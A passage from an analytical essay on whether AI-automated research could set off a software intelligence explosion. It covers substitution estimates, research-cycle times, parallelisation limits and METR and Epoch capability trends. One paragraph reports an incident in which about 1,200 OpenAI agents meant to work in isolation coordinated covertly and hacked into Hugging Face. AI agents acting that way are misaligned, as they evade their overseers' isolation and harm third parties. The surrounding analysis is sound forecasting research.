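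The manufacturing data also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but not of workers becoming much cleverer or thinking much faster. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, the median guess was about a sixfold speed-up if everyone were as good as the best person. That would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 before AI had surpassed any human expert. It is only a guess by a few people, but it suggests that ρ = −0.4 is too pessimistic.

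Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what unlimited thinking could do, such as designing better experiments and improving every part of the software. He notes that AI researchers can run smaller experiments, an option with no obvious equivalent in washing-machine factories. He also argues that AI companies need only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments, such as giving existing models better tools. These arguments are reasonable, but Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could still accept a low ceiling.

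He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

A 100,000-fold improvement in software efficiency within a year would be very difficult if ρ is in the lower part of Davidson's range. Suppose λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. With a fixed amount of experimentation and unlimited labour from the first day, the improvement would take about 3.7 years at ρ = −0.1 and about 470 years at ρ = −0.2. To finish within a year, ρ would have to be about −0.09 or closer to zero. Davidson's estimate therefore relies heavily on his argument that experiments need less computing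 power as software improves.

### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one for AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ from how the companies' use of computing power per researcher changed with its price relative to wages. If that relative price halves, a company with a σ of 0.7 will use 1.6 times as much computing power per researcher, so the share of its budget that goes to computing will fall. With a σ of 2.58, it will use six times as much, and that share will rise.

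Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their use of it so much that Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58. By this estimate, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, and an explosion is possible if r is above 1.

But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may be too small to be informative about a model trained in 2024. So in a second version, Whitfill and Wu replace computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. While computing power became cheaper relative to researchers, these experiments became more expensive. If each operation costs half as much but the largest training run uses ten times as many, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies kept paying for the experiments instead of relying on extra staff, as buyers do when they can't replace an input, and the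 estimate of σ falls to −0.10.

σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, and even unlimited extra labour would not speed up progress. When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, the estimate is only about two standard errors below the manufacturing figure of 0.7.

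They repeated both calculations with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ for computing power | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

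Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. This overstates the similarity, since the estimate of 0.89 is below 1 and would make computing power and labour complements rather than substitutes. The complementarity would be mild, however, because with equal weights the ceiling would be about 325-fold.

A more serious problem is that companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always one-third of what they used for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company in every year. The second estimate therefore can't show how companies changed that number when prices changed, and depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed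 a lot. The staff figures also don't separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

An estimate near zero is also hard to reconcile with the past decade. Davidson argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen significantly, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI computing power. If progress depended strictly on such experiments, it should have slowed, but it didn't. This argument is fairly strong, but it is weakened by Gundlach and colleagues' finding that much of the measured improvement came from existing algorithms that work better at larger scale. That part of the improvement could have continued with fewer useful experiments.

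Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but taking the size of the largest models into account completely changes its answer, which shouldn't happen if it is correct. The second recognizes that experiments on larger models need more computing power, though it probably exaggerates this need by assuming that useful experiments have to grow exactly as fast as the models do.

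### How large a useful experiment has to be

The two versions differ on what happens when software becomes twice as efficient. If researchers keep experimenting on models of the same ability, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. The efficiency gain also doubles AI labour. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles E whatever the value of ρ, so there is no longer a ceiling. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, even if labour and experiments are strong complements.

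If useful experiments have to use models as capable as the latest ones, efficiency gains don't let researchers run more experiments, and computing power still limits their progress. A given ability takes less computing power than before, but each experiment now has to use a more capable model, which offsets the reduction.

The effective compute of a useful experiment may rise, but more slowly than that of the largest models. The formula then gives a threshold that companies could check. Suppose σ is below 1 and r is 1.39. In the long run the scarcer input limits progress, so progress accelerates only if the number of useful experiments grows at least 72% as fast as software, measured in doublings. For that to happen, the effective compute of a useful experiment can rise at most 3.6-fold when that of the largest models rises 100-fold. If r is 1.9, as in the central estimate for language models,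 it can rise about ninefold.

AI companies probably have records that would help answer this question. For each improvement they adopted, they could report the size of the smallest experiment that convinced them it worked and the size of their largest model at the time. Labour can make up for a great deal of scarce computing power if those experiments stayed about the same size while the models grew, but not if both grew together. Actual yearly figures for research computing could also replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption of one-third.

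Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to much larger ones, and further research might improve these predictions. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and confirm. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer fits this pattern.

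Past records can't show whether AI researchers would be better than people at learning from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this skill in their model as a number, x, which is 1,000 if researchers can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of full size. A constant x, however large, doesn't affect whether progress explodes. But if x kept rising as AI improved, the same chips could run a growing number of useful experiments.

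One possible test is to give researchers of different ability, human or AI, the results of small training runs, ask them to predict which changes will help in a much larger model, and then train that model to check their predictions. If better researchers can make equally accurate predictions from smaller runs, x rises with ability. The list of changes should include some like the Transformer, because a test with only routine improvements would make extrapolation look easier than it is.

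Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. Small changes in staff would reveal little, because even ten times as much labour raises effort 2.4-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2-fold at ρ = 0. A thousand times as much raises it 4.9-fold and 32-fold, respectively. A company could not hire that many people for an experiment, but it could have a thousand AI agents share a computing budget meant for one.

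Such a trial would also have to vary the computing budget. If a thousandfold increase in labour made progress only about five times as fast, the cause could be scarce computing power or duplicated work (a low λ). Increasing labour and computing power together would help show which, because a tenfold increase in both would make progress ten times as fast if λ is 1 but only about three times as fast if λ is 0.5. The agents would need to be nearly as good as human researchers, because a thousand agents with poor judgement might add little however much computing power they had.

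## How fast research cycles can run and how much work can run in parallel

Even a company with unlimited chips and brilliant AI researchers would have to test an idea, train a model that uses it and put that model to use before the idea could help produce the next one. Jones's equation leaves out this delay, and in August 2026 Ord worked out what difference it makes. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time*, by analogy with population growth, where the term means the average age at which parents have their children.

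AI has many such loops, and their lengths differ enormously. Ord thinks it could take decades to design a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Developing better methods for a model's main training takes months. An agent can take just seconds to rewrite its *scaffold*, the software around the model that organises its work. But the shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that kept rewriting its scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements if the model inside never changed.

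### When capability can reach infinity

Ord treats progress as a series of separate cycles, each of which takes some time and adds something to capability. He proves that growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many cycles.
- The gains add up without limit.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability never passes that total, however many cycles there are. But if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles finish by a finite date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

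In Solomonoff's example, faster chips speed up the AI researchers who design the next ones. The example meets both conditions because each cycle takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year and so on, for a total of four years.

According to Ord, Moravec later found that the speed-up doesn't have to be exponential for the total time to stay finite. If the first generation of chips takes two years and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the cycles take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the cycles take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit even though the cycle times shrink towards zero.

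The size of the gains matters little compared with how fast generation times shrink. Adding one unit of capability per cycle is enough if generation times shrink fast enough, and even enormous gains are not enough if they don't.

The difference between finite and infinite growth can matter less than it sounds, though. Suppose the first cycle takes six months, the second three, the third two, and the nth 6/n months. These times add up to infinity, so capability would still be finite at any given date. But 1,000 cycles would be finished in 45 months, and if each doubled capability, the total increase would be a factor of 2^1000, which would be alarming even though it is finite.

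### Why doubling time can mislead

The theorem is about generation time, which is easy to confuse with doubling time. A cycle's doubling time is its length divided by the number of doublings it produces. A cycle that doubles capability in one month therefore has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two months, although the second takes twice as long to feed back into research.

Suppose every cycle takes three months, but the gains get larger:

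| Cycle | Length | Gain | Doubling time | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 2× | 3 months | 2 |
| 2 | 3 months | 4× | 1.5 months | 8 |
| 3 | 3 months | 16× | 0.75 months | 128 |
| 4 | 3 months | 256× | 0.375 months | 32,768 |

The doubling time halves with every cycle, so capability grows far faster than exponentially. It is still finite at every date, because each cycle takes three months and only four finish in a year. If each doubling instead took half as long as the last, capability would reach infinity within six months.

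Growth of this kind can occur even without delays, as in an equation of Ord's mentioned earlier:

dA/dt = A·log A

The percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, but A never becomes infinite. Dividing both sides of the equation by A leaves the rate at which log A increases on the left and log A on the right, so log A grows exponentially. Doubling log A means squaring A. If A takes a year to go from 10 to 100, it takes another year to reach 10,000, another to reach 100 million and another to reach 10¹⁶. Each squaring takes the same amount of time, and A would need infinitely many of them to become infinite, so it is still finite after any finite time.

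Ord reports that Kurzweil found this equation more plausible than ones that reach infinity, and thought the long-run data already showed such growth. In a continuous equation, growing faster than exponentially without reaching infinity requires a rather special formula, since growth proportional to A·(log A)² does reach infinity. But if the generation time can't fall towards zero, any super-exponential growth stays finite. Ord therefore considers finite super-exponential growth the normal case for AI.

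### What a minimum cycle time does

Suppose each cycle doubles capability, the first takes six months, and each later one is 25% shorter. If cycles can keep getting shorter indefinitely, their lengths add up to 6/0.25, or 24 months, at which point capability reaches infinity. If no cycle can take less than a month, however, the first seven take 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5, 1.9, 1.4 and 1.1 months, or about 21 months in total. The eighth would take 0.8 months, so the minimum applies, and from then on capability doubles once a month.

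| Shortest possible cycle | Steady doubling begins after | Capability after 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | never | infinite | – |
| 1 month | 21 months | 1,024× | 4.2 million× |
| 3 months | 14 months | 64× | 1,024× |
| 6 months | 0 months | 16× | 64× |

During the first year, no one could tell from the cycle lengths alone whether the minimum was one month or zero. By the third year, a one-month minimum leads to a level 4,096 times as high as a three-month minimum does.

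Ord thinks that some minimum is particularly likely, so he expects an intelligence explosion to have several phases:

1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and AI improves at a roughly steady percentage rate.
2. **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycles, so growth is super-exponential.
3. **Machine-speed exponential.** The cycles can't get any shorter, and progress settles at a much higher steady rate.
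4. **Plateau.** AI approaches the limits of its hardware, its algorithms, its training data or intelligence itself, and progress levels off.

This sequence is plausible, but the machine-speed exponential also requires every cycle to bring the same percentage gain. In Jones's equation, if r is above 1, a growing AI workforce makes the percentage gain larger each cycle, so progress would keep accelerating even after the cycles stopped getting shorter. Growth would stay exponential only if something also limited how much a company could achieve within one cycle.

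Steady growth at machine speed could still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made human progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth without any change in the shape of the curve.

### How long a cycle takes now

Training is the best-known part of the cycle. Chan and colleagues report that leading training runs can take three months or more. If turning an idea into a better AI researcher requires a new model, the whole cycle takes longer than the training run, because researchers must first find and test the idea, and the company must test the finished model before using it. Burtsev assumes half a year for the whole cycle in most of his simulations.

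The time between model releases doesn't measure the length of a research cycle either. A company might release a model every month because it has several in development, even if each idea takes six months to produce a model that is better at research. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and for later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Chan and colleagues also want better data on slow processes, since they found no direct evidence of how much these hold back progress.

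Their own 17-month calculation, in which AI researchers improve continuously, shows how much the delay could matter. Suppose instead that the researchers all use the same model until a new one replaces it at fixed intervals. With the same starting speed and the same values of λ and β, the improvement takes longer:

| Better AI joins the research | Time until software is 370 times as good |
|---|---|
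| Continuously | 17 months |
| Every month | 21 months |
| Every 3 months | 27 months |
| Every 6 months | 34 months |

A three-month delay makes this takeoff about 60% longer but doesn't stop it from accelerating. Software improves 1.4-fold in the first cycle and 3.5-fold in the ninth. The calculation probably exaggerates the delay, because some improvements don't need a new model. If programmers find a way to run the current model twice as efficiently, the company can have twice as many AI researchers almost immediately.

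Burtsev derives a more general limit. An unexpected gain can grow in each cycle by at most a factor of the reproduction number, however much research a company does. If that number is 1.39 and a cycle takes six months, a lead (measured in doublings of capability) takes at least 12.6 months to become twice as large. Halving the cycle time halves this minimum. Once the company is close to the limit, though, more money or computing power helps only if it shortens the cycle.

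Takeoff can still be short when research cycles are long. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, superintelligence arrives 0.45 years after AGI, even though improvements in AI take 0.5 years to feed back into research. All the AI systems that speed up research in that interval therefore predate AGI. If they make research fast enough, AI can pass both milestones within a single cycle. Burtsev's thresholds for AGI and superintelligence are only illustrative, so the scenario isn't a forecast.

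### Whether companies must retrain from scratch

Researchers disagree about whether retraining, the slowest part of the cycle, can be shortened. If every real advance requires training a new model from scratch for three months, at most four such advances can follow one another each year. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could get around this limit by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, or by using more efficient training to reach a given level of ability sooner. They don't know how much either would help.

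The second method could satisfy both of Ord's conditions even if the company trained every model from scratch, provided nothing else in the cycle took any time. Suppose each generation of AI makes training four times as efficient. The company could then finish each run in half the time of the previous one, with twice the effective compute. If the first run took three months, the next would take 1.5 months, then 0.75, and so on. All the runs together would take six months, while effective compute would grow without limit.

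Ord discusses a similar idea from Eth and Davidson of Forethought, in which AI repeatedly speeds up the training of its successor. None of the three thinks this could go on forever. A training run is largely a series of steps, each dependent on the one before. If a run needed 100,000 steps and each took at least a second, it would last at least about 28 hours, even with unlimited chips. More efficient methods might reduce the number of steps, but a company would eventually also have to wait for data, experiments or safety tests.

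Work other than training may become the bottleneck sooner. If a six-month cycle consists of three months of training and three of other work, making training ten times as fast only cuts the cycle to 3.3 months. To get it below one month, the company would also have to speed up the other work more than fourfold.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, retraining barely changed the results. One likely reason is that progress in their median case accelerated only modestly after the initial jump, so there was little acceleration for retraining to slow. Retraining matters more under assumptions like those behind the 17-month calculation, where the last few doublings would otherwise take less than a month each. Retraining therefore seems more likely to slow an explosion, or cut off its most extreme part, than to prevent one.

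### How many researchers can work at once

If a cycle can't get shorter, a company can still try to do more within it. Jones's equation puts no limit on this. If λ is 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, rejects this assumption. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

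In his model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of research effort or the ability to divide it up and combine the results. He calls this ability *parallelisation technology*, which includes simulators that let engineers test many changes at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Better technology raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time, but that number is always finite.

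Trammell gives two reasons for the limit. First, experiments have *serial depth*, meaning that some computations have to wait for the results of others. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but each experiment finishes sooner only if the technology improves, for instance through faster chips. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. They can't get around this by testing every possible model, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion models to test.

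Historically, Trammell thinks, a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them. Full automation could reverse this, because the number of AI researchers might grow extremely fast. He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual equation still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
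- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Jones's equation can give a rough estimate of how much a limit on the useful number of AI researchers matters. The table assumes that the number of researchers has already reached this limit. It uses the earlier values of 1 for λ and 0.72 for β, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. The first column compares how fast the limit rises with how fast software improves, both measured in doublings.

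| Growth of the limit, relative to software | Each doubling of software takes | Growth is ten times faster after |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% as long as the last | 23 months |
| 90% | 88% as long | 35 months |
| 80% | 95% as long | 6.3 years |
| 72% | just as long | never |
| 50% | 116% as long | never |

The 80% row is barely an explosion, since software would have to improve about three trillion-fold before growth became ten times faster. The 72% threshold is just 1/r for the assumed r of 1.39, because an explosion requires the limit to rise at least 1/r times as fast as software. If r is below 1, there is no explosion in Trammell's model either. An estimate above 1 is still informative, but it is no longer enough to predict an explosion.

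A limit on how many researchers can be useful could also provide the missing condition for Ord's machine-speed exponential. If cycles can't get shorter and the number of useful researchers grows only fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, each cycle brings the same percentage gain.

Trammell expects that automation could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, because AI researchers can begin with identical knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. AI could also speed up research without adding more researchers, for example by developing better research taste. Greater variety among AI researchers would help too, because copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

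### Measuring the limit

*AgentRxiv* (2025) reports some early evidence on how AI agents work in parallel. In its experiment, three automated laboratories running at the same time each produced 40 papers. They took about 55 hours on average and cost $280 in total, compared with 51 hours and $92 for a single laboratory working alone. The three reached given levels of performance sooner, but some of their work was redundant. Three laboratories are far too few to show where adding more would stop helping.

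Large groups of agents can coordinate in some settings. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that agents could coordinate on research, where they would have to build on one another's results for much longer.

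Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period matters because progress also slows as easy improvements run out, which could be mistaken for a limit on parallel work. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

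To distinguish the three cases, researchers would have to repeat the experiment as AI improved. Suppose extra agents stop helping beyond 100 at first, and beyond 300 once AI software is four times as good. The limit would have risen 79% as fast as software, which is enough for a slow explosion if the threshold is 72%. If the limit had risen only to 250, the figure would be 66%, and progress would slow down. The measurement would have to be quite precise, and NanoGPT might overestimate the limit for leading models, whose experiments take much longer to run.

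## Whether progress is already accelerating, and on which scale

AI companies already use AI in their own research, and if this feedback is strong, their models should be improving at an increasing rate. People mostly look for this acceleration in two records, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both show faster progress since about 2024, but the shape of each curve depends partly on the scale its makers chose.

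### One record, several shapes

Ord notes that some papers describe chess programs as improving only linearly, because their Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 200 points a year. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

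| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 4 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its share of wins levels off. All three columns describe the same program, so the shape of its progress depends on which measure is used.

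Growth to infinity is harder to create or remove by changing the scale. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm does so on the same date. But this fails if the new scale has a maximum. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. Suppose an AI gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a month. It starts with one mistake in every 10 tasks, then makes one in 20 after 5 months, one in 40 after 7.5 months, and one in 80 after 8.75 months. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, exactly as in hyperbolic growth, and after ten months the number of tasks per mistake is infinite. Over the same ten months, reliability has only risen steadily from 90% to 100%.

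Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this measure. An infinite time horizon would mean that an AI could do the kinds of tasks in METR's tests perfectly, however long they were. That AI might still be unable to keep learning on the job, or might need far more examples than a person does. Ord also points out that a time horizon measures duration, not speed, so even an infinite one wouldn't make research cycles much shorter.

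### Task lengths and test scores

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR gives the AI six attempts at each task and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

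*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Results from later models confirmed the speedup. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling about every three and a half months among recent models, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports one roughly every four months. Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

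The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, it later estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. The highest score in September 2026 was 167, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

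The ECI and time-horizon records agree closely, although one is measured in points and the other in doublings. This is because the ECI behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon, as an Elo rating does with the odds of winning. Before 2024, the ECI rose by about 8 points a year while the horizon doubled 1.7 times a year. Since then, the ECI has risen by about 15 points a year and the horizon has doubled three times a year. In both periods, one doubling went with about five points. Both records therefore show a switch from one steady pace to another nearly twice as fast, whereas a software explosion would require a pace that keeps rising.

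How dramatic this progress looks also depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score, so a steady gain of 15 points a year becomes growth of about three million-fold a year. They estimate that tenfold more training compute raises the score by about 15 points, so a year's progress on the index is about what a company would get from ten times the effective compute.

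### How far to trust the time horizons

Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time humans need for them rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

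The easy stretch that Fithian found may have exaggerated the acceleration in 2024, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Anthropic gives horizons of about 4 minutes for one of its models in March 2024, an hour and a half for another a year later, and 12 hours for a third a year after that. The horizon doubled about 4.5 times in the first year and three times in the second, so progress slowed across these three examples. The first year included most of the easy stretch. The second year lay beyond it, but three doublings a year is still much faster than one every seven months.

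Uncertainty about how long people take has less effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that no person had completed. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect the time between doublings. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to better people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and the doubling time wrong too.

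The biggest limitation is at the top of the scale. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. This matters because a sharp acceleration would appear first in the newest models.

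METR fits an exponential curve because, for models released from 2019 to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also saw no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. The comparison leaves out models released after March 2025, which matter most for judging whether progress is accelerating.

In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests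 of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published the most figures about its own use of AI. By May 2026, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it added to its systems, up from a few percent before February 2025, and its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. The 26% share of research and development that it reports for August 2026 is closer to the measure required for a takeoff calculation. Other companies are less specific. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that its staff use AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google as saying that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code.

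Some of Anthropic's tests compare AI with people directly. When it asked models to speed up a small training program, the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also asked models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A model acting as judge preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's decision 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The second test is more relevant to research judgement, but Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a poor decision, so it doesn't show that AI has better judgement in general.

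Staff estimates of their own productivity gains are weaker evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's poor record at judging such effects. Even accurate answers would describe each person's work rather than the company's progress.

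### Two accounts of the latest year

METR then tried to measure the pace of progress across Anthropic. From August to October 2026, it examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It published the result on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of tests, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

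METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though with great uncertainty. If that estimate is right, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding in September that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace.

The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding internal models raised an earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9. This may explain why the public ECI record looks steady while METR found acceleration at one company.

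There are good reasons for caution about this result. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Still, this is the best available evidence that AI has sped up a leading company's progress, because it comes from measuring the models themselves instead of asking people how productive they feel.

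Data from OpenAI, however, suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of real research tasks inside OpenAI that the company's systems completed 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. The 80% threshold doesn't explain the difference, since METR finds very similar trends at success rates of 50% and 80%.

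METR and Naam could both be right. They studied different companies and different kinds of work, and four months is a short time. If AI is improving quickly at well-defined tasks and slowly at messy ones, the speed of takeoff depends on which kind limits AI research. METR's staff interviews suggest that people still direct most of the work at Anthropic, with AI as an assistant.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

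Progress can double in speed without reaching self-sustaining acceleration, in which the pace keeps rising without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues check whether a 1% improvement in software eventually leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, through more capable AI and more research effort.

They multiply three numbers, each of which describes one step of the loop:

- **From research to software.** Software efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so they put the return to research at 1.
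- **From software to capability.** A 1% improvement in software adds about 0.065 points to the ECI score. This assumes that better software helps as much as an equal percentage of extra training compute.
- **From capability to research.** This is the least certain step. With the other two numbers fixed, each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself.

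The estimate of the third number starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff now do four times as much, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. In that case, a 1% improvement in software increases research effort by about 0.56%, which later improves software by another 0.56%, then by 0.32% and so on. Including the original 1%, the total improvement is about 2.3%. AI can therefore more than double the effect of a discovery even when the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration.

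Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the threshold hasn't been reached, but the feedback appears to be getting stronger. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and people's labour is only one input to research, so the true figure may be well below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

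The result is also sensitive to the return to research. If the return were 1.8 instead of 1, 9% per point would be enough. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is slightly higher than 1.8, although it counts only people as research input. Two coauthors call the calibration "very loose" in METR's notes on the paper and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Much of the missing information is in the companies' records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. They also ask, as Chan and colleagues do, for a breakdown of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the cost of running AI researchers. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, but not the share itself.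 An easier request is for companies to ask their research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Why a few fast years settle little

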